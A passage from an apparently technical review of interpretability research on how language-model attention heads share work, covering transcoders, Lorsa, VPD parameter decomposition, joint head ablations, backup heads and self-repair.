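Comparing the features gives some evidence against this explanation. Jermyn and colleagues found that single-head features attended much more often than multi-head features between tokens that seemed unrelated or didn't fit the feature's usual pattern. If the multi-head version had mainly merged unrelated behaviours, splitting them up should have made the features clearer. In the "is a digit" example, each single-head feature would then have a simpler pattern than the merged one.

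Attention superposition, however, would explain why they became less clear. Suppose one head attends to an opening quotation mark both from words inside the quotation and from the ends of paragraphs, while another attends to it only from the ends of paragraphs. Subtracting the second pattern from the first leaves only the attention from inside the quotation. A feature tied only to the first head would also be active at the ends of paragraphs, where it might seem unrelated to the quotation. The encoder can't correct this because its input comes only from the token that the information comes from, not the one that receives it.

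This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. The researchers judged the features by inspection and report no counts, and a model with too little flexibility may learn messy features for other reasons. A useful control would be to train both versions on an artificial layer where each function is known to belong to one head. If the single-head version still needed two to four times as many active features there, the language model result would no longer support superposition.

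### Clusters of features with similar head loadings

If the same heads regularly work together, many features should have similar head-loading vectors. Jermyn and colleagues found that this was especially true of induction features. These features loaded mainly on known induction heads, and several often had almost identical loadings. Other clusters contained features that locate a token within its sentence or clause, features probably involved in predicting delimiters, and features for induction in code.

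Features with similar head loadings also had related meanings, which is informative because the training uses no labels for what features mean. However, a single head with one general function would also produce a cluster, since all its features would load only on that head. A cluster is evidence for a head group only if its features all have large loadings on the same several heads.

The size of a cluster may reflect how many different pieces of information its heads can move with the same attention pattern. Each transcoder feature can read only one direction and write one direction. If a group of heads can copy a thousand different pieces of information using the same attention pattern, the transcoder may need a thousand features with the same head loadings. A skip-trigram needs only one feature because it always moves the same piece of information.

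The researchers therefore thought they might find many small clusters for skip-trigrams and similar rules, and a few large ones for induction and other kinds of copying. To check, they used k-means, which divides the vectors into $k$ clusters so that each vector is close to the average of its own cluster. They tried values of $k$ across many orders of magnitude.

The cluster sizes always followed a smooth power law, meaning that the number of clusters falls by the same factor each time the size doubles. For example, if clusters of 100 features are a quarter as common as clusters of 50, then clusters of 200 are a quarter as common as clusters of 100. There is no typical size and no gap between small and large clusters. An SAE trained on two layers at once gave similar results. Jermyn and colleagues conclude that there may be a continuum between narrow rules and broad copying.

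The power law in cluster sizes doesn't show whether the clusters are distinct, because clusters can have clear boundaries even if their sizes vary smoothly. To find out, we would need to know how many features have loadings that fall between two clusters. Without that information, the power law mainly suggests that cluster size is a poor way to decide which groups to count.

### Replacing the heads with thousands of smaller ones

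The third project, *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025), replaced the attention layers of two open models with layers that have far more heads. Its method, low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa), trains each new layer to reproduce the output of the original.

In Pythia-160M, a Lorsa layer has about 6,000 small heads in place of the original 12. To avoid confusion, we can call them units. Each unit reads one direction and writes one direction, and only the 64 most active units write at any token. The strength of unit $u$ at position $i$ is

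$$z_i^{u} = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^{u}\, v_j^{u}$$

where $v_j^u$ is a single number that the unit reads at position $j$. Like a transcoder feature, a unit moves one piece of information, but Lorsa learns new attention patterns rather than combining the old ones.

Giving every unit its own query and key weights would require many more parameters, so 64 units share each set, which leaves 96 different attention patterns per layer. He and colleagues also tried fixing the query and key weights at their values in the original heads. This left 12.4% of the variance in the layer's output unexplained, compared with 11.3% when Lorsa learned the weights from scratch. The original heads' patterns are therefore enough to reproduce most of the layer's output, although the learned patterns do slightly better.

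The researchers then measured how the units correspond to the original heads. They expressed each unit's output as a combination of the original heads' outputs, averaged the heads' shares over more than a million tokens, and counted how many heads it took to exceed 90% of the total:

| Original heads needed to exceed 90% | Share of units in Pythia-160M |
|---|---|
| One | about 1/2 |
| Two | about 1/4 |
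| Three | about 1/8 |
| More than three | about 1/8 |

About half of the units depend on more than one head, with no clear trend across layers. The study's main text cites the same analysis but gives only 25% as the share of units that depend on several heads. That would match the units that need three or more heads, but the breakdown and the appendix's summary both put the total at about half, so that figure is better supported.

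The result depends on the cut-off and on how negative shares are treated. A unit that gets 85% of its output from one head and 15% from another counts as needing two heads, as does a unit with an even split. A unit with shares of 130% and −30% counts as needing only one.

One unit that performs induction for the word "you" is split almost evenly between heads L5H0 and L5H7. When He and colleagues measured each head's effect on induction in general, L5H0's was more than six times as large as L5H7's. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the first measures shares of a unit's output and the second measures effects on predictions. Still, they suggest that a head with a small overall role in induction can have a large role for a particular word.

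### Why the figures differ

| Method | Model | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-output SAEs | GPT-2 small | Heads whose ten top features aren't all related | about 90% |
| Multitoken transcoders | An 18-layer language model | Active features needed if each can use only one head | 2 to 4 times as many |
| Lorsa | Pythia-160M | Units that need more than one head to exceed 90% of their output | about half |

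Only the Lorsa figure is a proportion of units that depend on several heads. The SAE figure is a proportion of heads, and the transcoder figure is a ratio that gives more weight to features that are active often. The Lorsa figure counts every unit equally, however often it is active. If the units that use several heads were also the most active, most of the layer's activity could depend on several heads even though only about half of the units did.

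SAEs and transcoders can also describe the same group of heads differently. The three boundary heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku each write along a different direction, and the sum of their outputs represents the distance to the end of the line. An SAE could learn one feature for "about ten characters remaining" that depends on all three heads. A transcoder feature can write in only one direction, so a transcoder would probably describe the group with separate features, each relying mainly on one head, and these would not show the division of labour.

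The definition of a unit matters just as much for copying. Before developing transcoders, Jermyn and colleagues tried to train a wide layer with many heads, much as Lorsa does, but had trouble getting it to train well. They wanted a penalty that would split independent rules into separate heads but keep an induction mechanism together. If the query-key part of a head uses $r_{QK}$ dimensions and the value-output part uses $r_{OV}$, all with equal strength, their penalty for the head is proportional to

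$$(r_{QK}\, r_{OV})^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2} < \beta < 1$$

With $\beta = 0.75$, ten independent skip-trigrams in one head use ten dimensions in each part and incur a penalty of $100^{0.75} \approx 32$. The penalty is lower for separate heads, since ten heads with one skip-trigram each incur only 10 in total. For an induction mechanism that needs ten dimensions to find the right token and ten to copy its contents, the penalty is instead lower for a single head. It is again about 32 for one head, but splitting the copying among ten heads would raise it to $10 \times 10^{0.75} \approx 56$, because each would still need all ten dimensions to find the token.

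Lorsa and the transcoders, by contrast, divide a single induction mechanism into many units, because each unit can copy only one direction. Each of these units is counted, so if the mechanism uses two heads, it could add hundreds of two-head units to the total. Counting mechanisms could therefore give a very different answer from counting units.

Some functions also require several units. When Llama-3.1-8B receives the prompt "36+62=", three Lorsa units in layer 16 respond to the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and a third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions. Three units in layer 15 identify 62 in a similar way. Counting the heads behind each unit would not measure how units combine, so a layer could have many functions that depend on several heads even if every unit depended on only one.

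The choice of features can also affect the result. Jermyn and colleagues tested a version in which an SAE chose the features and a transcoder learned only how a single head should move each one. These features were much harder to interpret than those of an ordinary single-head transcoder, so the features that best describe a layer's input may not best describe what attention moves. The finding also suggests that where a head attends and what it moves are linked, so treating them separately could make a function appear to involve more heads than it does.

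Training may also affect how many heads a function uses. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* tested the open model OLMo on copying text, with and without extra training that makes attention sparser. In the sparser version, substantially fewer heads accounted for 90% of the model's behaviour on the task. These heads can be in different layers, so the result doesn't directly measure groups within a layer. But it suggests that the proportions in Pythia-160M may not apply to models trained in other ways.

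The version of the Lorsa paper that He, Wang and colleagues (2026) presented at ICLR under the same title adds a type of induction head that works with characters rather than whole tokens. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers a tool for Qwen3-1.7B that combines Lorsa with transcoders for the MLPs. For each Lorsa unit, the tool lists the pairs of query and key features that contributed most to the unit's attention. Repeating the count of heads per unit in Qwen3-1.7B would be a good test of the Pythia estimate, particularly if researchers weighted units by their activity and reported results for several thresholds.

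## Do the model's weights contain units that cross heads?

SAEs, transcoders and Lorsa describe an attention layer using new components trained to imitate it. Parameter decomposition instead splits the model's own weights into parts. If one of these parts spans several heads and has a recognisable function, that would be fairly direct evidence that the heads share a unit of computation.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues tried this on a small language model using adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). An earlier version of the method found an induction circuit in a toy model (*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, 2025).

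### Cutting a weight matrix into pieces

VPD trains the pieces and a measure of their importance together. It combines three requirements:

1. The pieces must add up to the original weights. VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of subcomponents, $W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$. Each one reads a single direction $v_c$ of the input and writes a single direction $u_c$ of the output, so it is a matrix of rank one. A remainder term makes the sum exact, and training keeps that term small.
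2. Few pieces may matter at any one token. A second transformer reads the model's activations and gives each subcomponent an importance $g$ between 0 and 1 at every token. Training penalises high importances.
3. The model must work without the rest. VPD multiplies each subcomponent by a number between $g$ and 1, so it can remove an unimportant piece wholly or partly but must keep a fully important one. The model's predictions should stay the same for every permitted combination. Nobody could try them all, so training draws some at random and searches for others that do as much damage as possible.

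The search for damaging combinations is the adversarial part, and it matters when pieces cancel each other. In the toy model with the "keep" phrases, the two heads cancel out when "keep" is absent. Removing both then changes nothing, so a test that always removes them together could make both seem unimportant. An adversarial search would remove only one, which changes the prediction.

Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in the web version of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, show how much difference this makes in the language model. On the prompt "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Six subcomponents on their own raise it to 0.895, but it drops below 0.0005 when an adversary chooses how much of the other subcomponents to leave in. The six can produce the answer, but they don't suppress the computations that would favour other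 words. When the researchers required the set to withstand the adversary, it grew to 150 subcomponents.

### Weight in every head

The model has four layers, six attention heads per layer and 67 million parameters. It was trained on The Pile, a large public collection of text. VPD had 38,912 subcomponents available for the model's 24 weight matrices and used about 10,000 of them. On average, 205 were important at a given token.

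A subcomponent can cross heads because a layer's query matrix stacks the query matrices of all its heads. A query subcomponent reads one direction of the residual stream and writes a vector made of six slices of 128 numbers, one slice per head. When the direction is present, the subcomponent adds each slice to the corresponding head's query. If five of the slices were zero, it would affect only one head.

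Bushnaq and colleagues measured the length of each slice in layer 1, which uses 15 query subcomponents and 48 key subcomponents. None of these subcomponents is confined to a single head, and most have some weight in all six. Value and output subcomponents are spread similarly.

The researchers call this only weak evidence of computation across heads. A slice of a query has no effect unless it matches something in the keys of the same head. VPD also has no penalty for using more heads, so nothing in its training pushes a small, useless slice to exactly zero. A subcomponent can also have weight in every head while depending mainly on one or two. For example, query subcomponent 308 (q:308) has most of its weight in L1H3, less in L1H5 and a negligible amount elsewhere.

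### One rule for looking back

To find out whether the slices do anything, Bushnaq and colleagues studied particular kinds of attention, starting with attention to the previous token. L1H1 puts about 60% of its attention there, and other heads in the layer do the same less strongly. A conventional analysis would label L1H1 the layer's previous-token head.

Once the query and key matrices are sums of subcomponents, each attention score is a sum over pairs, with one query piece and one key piece in each. If $x_t$ is the residual stream at the current token and $x_s$ the stream at an earlier one, the score in head $h$ is

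$$\text{score}^{(h)}_{ts} = \sum_{c,c'} (v_c \cdot x_t)\,\big(u_c^{(h)\top} R_{t-s}\, u_{c'}^{(h)}\big)\,(v_{c'} \cdot x_s)$$

up to a constant scaling factor. Here $c$ runs over the query subcomponents, $c'$ runs over the key subcomponents, and $u^{(h)}$ is the slice for head $h$. The matrix $R_{t-s}$ represents the model's rotation of queries and keys according to their positions, and it depends only on the distance between the two tokens. The factors that read the tokens are the same for all heads. A head can differ from the others only in the middle factor, which determines how strongly the pair acts at each distance.

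The largest query subcomponent in the layer, q:316, is important at 96.7% of tokens, and the largest key subcomponent, k:329, at 99.8%, so their presence gives almost no information about the text. If both are active at a roughly constant strength, their term in the attention score depends mainly on the distance between the tokens. In L1H1 and several other heads, this term is strongest for nearby tokens and becomes weak or negative further back.

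This comparison leaves out how large the term is in each head, because the researchers rescaled the values to the same average and spread in every head. Differences in the average don't matter, since adding a constant to all of a head's scores leaves its attention pattern unchanged. But doubling all the scores makes attention more concentrated, so two heads with the same curve could differ a lot in how strongly they attend to earlier tokens.

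Bushnaq and colleagues ablated query subcomponents and measured the change in average attention. Ablating q:316 greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended strongly to them. Ablating any other query subcomponent made no visible difference. However, q:316 also works with other key subcomponents, so ablating it removes more than one kind of attention.

In the other, more specific intervention, the researchers subtracted only the term for q:316 and k:329 from the attention scores on individual prompts. This destroyed attention to recent tokens in every head that had shown it strongly or moderately. They describe the combined results as strong evidence that the pair computes previous-token behaviour across heads.

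The results show that this attention has the same source in each head. They are less informative about whether the heads form a unit, because the intervention deletes the term from all six heads at once. Heads in one layer don't receive each other's outputs as input, so deleting the term in L1H1 alone would leave the other five heads' attention patterns unchanged.

An always-active subcomponent can also easily cross heads. Suppose three heads each learn independently to add a fixed vector to their queries, whatever the token. Stacked together, the three vectors form one long vector that is always present, which a single subcomponent can represent. VPD would therefore find one subcomponent with weight in all three heads.

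The average attention patterns had already shown that several heads attend to earlier tokens. The decomposition also shows that this part of each head's attention can be separated from the rest of what the head does.

### What the heads carry forward

If several heads follow the same rule for where to look, they may all be copying the same information, which would make them redundant. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore compared the heads' OV circuits. For heads $a$ and $b$, they computed

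$$S(M_a, M_b) = \frac{\langle M_a, M_b\rangle}{\|M_a\|\,\|M_b\|}$$

$M$ is $W_{OV}^\top W_{OV}$ when comparing what the heads read and $W_{OV} W_{OV}^\top$ when comparing where they write, where $W_{OV}$ is the head's OV product. The angle brackets denote the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two matrices. The similarity is 1 if two heads use the same directions in the same proportions and 0 if all of one head's directions are perpendicular to all of the other's. Unlike the projection kernel, it gives more weight to the directions that a head uses strongly.

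With 128 dimensions per head and 768 in the residual stream, two random heads have an expected similarity of about

$$\frac{128}{768 + 128 + 1} \approx 0.143$$

The researchers then weighted each direction by how much the model's activations vary along it, and estimated the corresponding baseline from simulated random heads. They left out L1H4, the only head in the layer that seemed to have no part in previous-token behaviour.

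The heads' reading similarities were close to or slightly below the baseline, and their writing similarities were close to or slightly above it. L1H0 and L1H2 overlapped with L1H1 in what they read about as much as expected by chance, while the remaining heads overlapped with it much less. In a direct comparison of whole OV products, only L1H1 and L1H2 were noticeably more alike than random matrices.

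The study's heading for this result uses the phrase "non-overlapping subspaces", which is stronger than the measurements support. The six heads have 6 × 128 = 768 dimensions between them, as many as the residual stream, so they could read from separate subspaces and score 0. Most pairs instead overlap about as much as one would expect of unrelated heads. The researchers describe the effects as very weak.

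Their interpretation is that the heads share a rule for where to look and differ in what they move. There is a good reason for a model to do this. If five heads had exactly the same attention pattern $A$, their summed output would be

$$\sum_{h=1}^{5}\sum_j A_{ij}\,W_{OV}^{(h)} x_j = \sum_j A_{ij}\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{5} W_{OV}^{(h)}\Big) x_j$$

Together they would act as one wide head that could move up to 640 dimensions of the previous token's residual stream instead of 128. The actual heads only roughly approximate this, since L1H1 attends to the previous token much more than the others do.

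This would be a different division of labour from the one among the boundary heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The sum of the boundary heads is useful because they respond at different distances, whereas the previous-token heads could have identical attention patterns and still be useful together.

But different subspaces can contain the same information. A token's identity affects many directions of the residual stream, and a random selection of 128 dimensions might be enough to recognise most tokens. Two heads could then read from separate subspaces and both output the information that the previous token was "princess". Researchers could test for this by training probes on each head's output to predict properties of the previous token, then checking whether any of them can be predicted from only one head.

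The measurement also isn't specific to previous-token behaviour. The researchers weighted the directions using tokens at which k:329 is important, but k:329 is important at nearly all tokens, so the result describes what the heads read and write in general, including information they move for other purposes.

### Looking back to punctuation

The same query subcomponent, q:316, also takes part in a more selective kind of attention. It interacts with k:119, which responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks, along with some common words such as "the" and "and". This key subcomponent is important at 16% of tokens. The pair makes heads attend to the boundaries between parts of a text, and Bushnaq and colleagues found that the heads do so at different ranges:

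| Head | Attention to boundary tokens |
|---|---|
| L1H0 and L1H5 | a few tokens back |
| L1H1 | mainly from a boundary token to itself |
| L1H2 | slight, and only very recent ones |
| L1H3 | less clear; a smaller set of boundary tokens, usually nearby |
| L1H4 | many tokens back |

The heads thus respond to the same kind of token but cover different distances, so this case resembles the boundary heads more than the previous-token case does. The evidence is weaker, however, because the ranges come from comparing interaction strengths and inspecting attention patterns on selected prompts, and the researchers report no ablation of this pair.

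k:119 is active on only some tokens, so the comparison of OV circuits can focus on those tokens. The heads again read from fairly dissimilar subspaces, but they write to somewhat more similar ones than random heads do. The value subcomponents that tend to be important together with k:119 respond to things like opening brackets, commas, semicolons and indentation, which a model could use to close a bracket or continue a list.

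Braun and colleagues trace one such use. In the text "< u , v >", the model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547 after "v". The explanation that survives adversarial testing contains only one query subcomponent in layer 1 at "v", q:316, and contains both k:329 and k:119 at the opening bracket. So the model attends to the opening bracket partly because it is recent and partly because it is a boundary. Ablating the layer's five relevant output subcomponents at "v" lowers the closing bracket's probability to 0.015. The layer's output therefore matters for the prediction, but the ablation doesn't separate the contributions of the two query-key pairs or of the individual heads.

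### "There is" and "it is"

Both behaviours involve a query piece that is almost always active. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for a more conditional case and chose q:308, which responds to linking verbs such as "is", "seems" and "remains". It usually matters only when "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb, as in "there is a problem". After "she" or "they", it still responds to the verb but usually has no effect on the output.

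The keys explain this. A query piece affects attention only if some earlier token has a matching key, and q:308 has two main partners. The first, k:218, responds to "it", and the second, k:485, responds most strongly to "there" but also to "here" and "it". Although both respond to "it", only k:218 has a noticeable effect in the phrase "make it probable". Together they help the model distinguish these constructions from ordinary statements about a person or thing, which tend to continue differently.

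The detector is crude, since a linking verb can attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence, and k:218 does not clearly distinguish "it is raining" from "it is mine". The two pairs also move similar information. The same four value subcomponents are the most likely to be important alongside either key subcomponent, while a fifth, which responds to "there", "where" and "here", is likely to be important only alongside k:485.

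Almost all of this interaction takes place in L1H3, with a small amount in L1H5. So the most specific of the three behaviours also comes closest to belonging to a single head, at least in attention. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, but it would make sense for subcomponents that read a general signal to cross more heads than those that read a rare one. One could test this across the layer by measuring how much of each subcomponent's effect comes from its strongest head and comparing this with how often the subcomponent is active.

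### Why this isn't necessarily superposition

Researchers sometimes use "attention head superposition" for any attention function spread over several heads. Bushnaq and colleagues reserve the term for layers that spread computations across fewer heads than there are computations, and they note that this may not happen in general. A function can be spread over several heads even when there is no shortage of heads. In the previous-token case, several heads implement one rule, so the layer could be using spare heads to carry more information.

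Layer 1 has more query and key subcomponents than heads, but a single computation can use several subcomponents. The "there is" detector, for example, uses three. Any query subcomponent can in principle interact with any key subcomponent, so the 15 query and 48 key subcomponents make 720 possible pairs, most of which may do nothing of interest. We would need to know how many separate functions these pairs perform to decide whether the layer is in superposition. The three cases do show that heads in the layer are polysemantic, since L1H1 takes part in both previous-token and boundary attention.

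### How much the method decides

VPD's penalties can favour subcomponents that cross heads. Suppose five heads respond to the same direction of the residual stream at the same tokens. VPD could represent this with five subcomponents, one per head, or with one subcomponent that has a slice for each head. The weights are identical either way, but the penalty on importance applies to five active subcomponents in the first case and only one in the second. Another penalty, on subcomponents that are important very often, also favours the single subcomponent here.

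If the heads use the direction on different tokens, the penalty on frequent use instead favours separate subcomponents, because each can be inactive most of the time. A subcomponent with substantial weight in several heads is therefore evidence that these heads respond to the same signal at the same time. A shared source of input is one of the two ways heads in a layer can be connected. The subcomponent doesn't show that the heads depend on one another or that later layers use their outputs together.

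Because each subcomponent is restricted to rank one, a rule that requires matching many different names would need many query and key subcomponents, even if it were a single mechanism. The researchers' procedure for grouping subcomponents into larger components only groups those that are important at the same token, but the query and key subcomponents of one attention rule often act at different tokens. The researchers therefore used interaction strengths to find the pairs described here, and the choice of which pairs belong together was partly theirs.

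The decomposition also loses some of the model's ability. Keeping only the pieces with any importance raises the prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.94, the level the model had reached after about 12% of its original training compute. The pieces that VPD marks as unimportant can also have large effects in unusual combinations. After an adversary searches for harmful ablations for 20 steps, the predictions diverge from the original model's by 0.83 on the researchers' measure, and after 320 steps they diverge by 40.2. Bushnaq and colleagues think the method should be more robust than this, but argue that complete robustness would be too strict a requirement, because an adversary can exploit random interference among pieces that normally do nothing.

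Repeating the decomposition with different random seeds gives only partly similar results. When the researchers matched each subcomponent with its closest counterpart in another run, the average cosine similarity was 0.52 for the directions they read and 0.48 for the directions they write, compared with about 0.13 before training. For whole subcomponents it was 0.28. Transcoders trained in the usual way on the same model's MLPs reached 0.81. The researchers suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. These averages over all subcomponents don't show whether the previous-token pair appears in every run and covers the same heads, which would be more useful to know for the question of head groups.

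All three attention cases come from one layer of one small model, and the method may not carry over easily to larger ones. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied VPD to an MLP matrix in Gemma-2-2B. They showed a language model four texts on which a subcomponent was active and one on which it wasn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. It succeeded 20% of the time, no better than chance, compared with 62% when they used their own method, which ties each piece of the weights to a feature in the activations.

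The comparison comes from Cao and colleagues, who developed the competing method. A low score in Gemma also doesn't invalidate the interpretations in the smaller model, where VPD's subcomponents scored about as well as ordinary transcoders. But Cao and colleagues also point out that a weight matrix has many possible decompositions, and the weights alone don't determine which one describes the mechanisms a model uses. Their method also outperformed VPD on an attention output matrix in Qwen-3-8B. Measuring how the pieces it produced are spread over Qwen's heads would show whether units that cross heads appear under a different method and in a much larger model.

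## How can a working group be told from a set of interchangeable heads?

Parameter decomposition can show that several heads respond to the same signal, and attribution can show that they contribute to the same result. Neither method shows whether all of the heads are necessary. Two heads with equal attribution scores may each do little without the other, or either one may be enough by itself. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to ablate the heads together as well as one at a time.

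### The interaction of two heads

Let $E_A$ be the effect of ablating head A, for example the resulting drop in the right answer's logit. Let $E_B$ be the effect of ablating head B, and $E_{AB}$ the effect of ablating both. The interaction of the two heads is

$$I_{AB} = E_{AB} - E_A - E_B$$

This is the exact version of the second-derivative term that Zhang and Wang left out when they ranked single heads. The table shows three invented cases.

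| Case | $E_A$ | $E_B$ | $E_{AB}$ | Interaction | Recovered by restoring only A | Recovered by restoring only B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Spares | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2.5 | +2.0 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Both needed | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.2 | −1.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The last two columns can be calculated from the others, since restoring A after ablating both heads recovers $E_{AB} - E_B$. This is nearly all of $E_{AB}$ if the heads are interchangeable and almost none of it if they work together.

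Since heads in the same layer don't read each other's outputs, they can interact only through later computation. If everything after the layer were linear, the heads' separate effects would sum to their joint effect and the interaction would be zero. A nonzero interaction means that an MLP, a later head or a normalisation step responds to the two outputs jointly. Heads in different layers can interact even in a linear model, because the later head can read the earlier one's output.

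Interaction measures whether one head's effect depends on the other, so two heads can do different jobs and still have zero interaction. In Adhikari's two-head model, one head raised the logits of both names and the other separated them, but their contributions to the logits added up independently.

The result also depends on what the researcher measures. In the earlier example, two heads each add 3 to the logit of a right answer that trails by 2 without them, and their interaction in logits is zero. If the researcher counts correct answers instead, removing either head alone has an effect of 0 and removing both has an effect of 1, so the heads look like spares. If the answer trails by 4 without them, the model needs both heads, so removing either one or both has an effect of 1, and the same heads look like partners.

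Testing heads in pairs isn't enough for larger groups. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the effect of patching a set of heads equals the sum of their separate effects plus one interaction for every pair, triple and larger subset. A layer of 12 heads has 4,083 of these interactions. If any one of three heads can do a task alone, removing one or two of them doesn't affect performance, so every pairwise interaction is zero and the redundancy appears only in the three-way interaction.

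The choice of prompts also affects the interactions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues scored each head twice, first by corrupting it in a normal run and then by restoring it in a run on a different prompt. Without interactions, the two scores would agree. On the task of choosing the right name, the rank correlation between the scores in GPT-2 small was 0.92 when the other prompt only swapped the names, but 0.51 when it used unrelated names. Larger changes to the input allow more interaction, so a pair of heads could look additive with one set of prompts and not with another.

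Researchers can also ablate the wrong thing by accident. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes code that zeroes part of a layer's output after the output matrix has mixed the heads. On a copying task, the effects measured this way had a correlation of 0.06 with those of a correct ablation, and the five most important heads under one method included none of the top five under the other.

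### Backup heads

The best-known spare heads belong to GPT-2 small's circuit for choosing the right name. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced the task to 26 heads in seven classes. One class, the name movers, consists of L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0. To knock out a head, the researchers replaced its output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This removes information about which name is right but keeps the fact that the head is outputting a name.

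When Wang and colleagues knocked out the name movers, other heads that don't normally move the right name to the output began to do so. They called these heads backup name movers. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) similarly reported that after one whole attention layer was ablated, a later one appeared to take over. Researchers now call such compensation self-repair.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much backup heads can hide the effect of an ablation. On their prompts, the right name led by 2.57 logits, and ablating all three name movers reduced the lead by only 0.28, while the direct contribution of the eight known backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. When the researchers ablated the name movers but held the backups at their original outputs,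 the lead fell by a further 0.57, so the change in the backups' outputs was compensating for the ablation.

Single-head ablation can underrate both the heads that normally perform a task and the backups that replace them. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can get the same score as an irrelevant head on any measure based on one head in the intact model. They instead remove a chosen set of heads and measure how much the effect of ablating each remaining head grows. This method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method they tested that used only the intact model.

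Removing other sets of three heads did similar damage but didn't reveal these backups, so the method detects more than a general response to damage. But researchers already knew this circuit had backups. Across four kinds of heads, including induction heads, the method's scores correlated only weakly with a direct measure of repair (average rank correlation 0.12).

A head can't be this kind of backup for another head in its own layer. If two heads in the same layer can replace each other, both must already be writing, and some later component must limit their combined effect. For example, an MLP neuron might respond fully to either head's output and no more strongly to both.

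### How far self-repair distorts single ablations

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair in ordinary text, ablating one head at a time. They compared the change in the right token's logit with the change in the head's direct contribution to it:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head directly adds 0.5 to a logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later computation has made up for the other 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several models showed this self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. For some tokens, ablating a useful head even improved the prediction. Dividing every ablation effect by a fixed factor would therefore not correct for self-repair.

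Part of the repair involves no change in any other component's output. The model rescales the residual stream before computing the logits, dividing it by a factor $S$ that grows with the length of the vector. Ablating a head usually shortens the vector, so the factor falls to $S'$ and everything that remains counts for more. If nothing else changes, the effect on the logit is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

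Suppose the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. Ablating the head then changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair.

This rescaling also affects heads in the same layer. Ablating L9H9 can raise L9H6's logit credit even though L9H6's output is unchanged, so a researcher should hold the scale fixed before interpreting the increase. When Gong and colleagues did this for the name-mover backups, their method separated those heads from others slightly better, so rescaling doesn't explain the backups.

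The usual account of backups as components that switch on is also in dispute. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that many of them oppose the signal all the time, so that ablating its source merely removes something for them to oppose. They tested this on true/false questions in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, they found one or two neurons that carried about half of the signal for the answer. They varied this signal $\lambda$ from its normal value (1) through zero to its opposite (−1), and measured the contribution of later components. If a component switches on when the signal is lost, its contribution should be flat and then rise. They instead found an approximately straight line:

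$$\text{contribution} = \text{constant} + \gamma\lambda$$

Ahmad and colleagues call a component a counterweight when its slope $\gamma$ is negative. Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the contributions at intermediate strengths fairly well. In GPT-2 small's name circuit, seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights. The evidence covers two narrow tasks, and the researchers note that another smooth curve might fit as well as the line.

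A counterweight can hide the size of an effect without making heads interchangeable. Suppose two heads in one layer add 1.0 and 1.2 to a logit, and a later component acts as a counterweight by removing 40% of whatever they add. Their separate effects are 0.60 and 0.72, and their joint effect is the sum, 1.32, so the interaction is zero. If the later component instead switched on only when most of the signal was gone, it would compensate for the loss of both heads but not for the loss of one, and the interaction would be negative. Measuring the heads jointly can therefore help to decide between these two accounts of self-repair.

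### Heads that look alike

Joint ablation takes a lot of compute, so it would be convenient if researchers could recognise interchangeable heads by their attention patterns. *What Does BERT Look At?* compared the attention of every pair of BERT's 144 heads using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and found similarity among heads in the same layer. This surprised the researchers because earlier work had improved machine translation by training heads to differ.

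They suggested that the apparent redundancy might come from attention dropout, which sets randomly chosen attention weights to zero during training. If training removed each weight 10% of the time, a single head would fail to read a given token 10% of the time, but two heads with the same pattern would both fail only 1% of the time. They didn't test this explanation. Training the same model with and without attention dropout could test it.

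Some of the similarity may also come from idle heads. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of BERT's attention goes to a marker that separates two passages, and the researchers argue that heads attend to it when their function doesn't apply. Two heads with different functions would then look alike most of the time. In layer 8, for example, head 10 links direct objects to their verbs with 87% accuracy, and head 11 links words such as "the" to their nouns with 94% accuracy.

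The sharpness of a head's attention is no better a guide to its importance. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) studied a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Two heads in its first layer had equally concentrated attention, but ablating one had a large effect and ablating the other had almost none. The second head could be unused or it could be a backup for other heads, and only ablating it together with them would show which.

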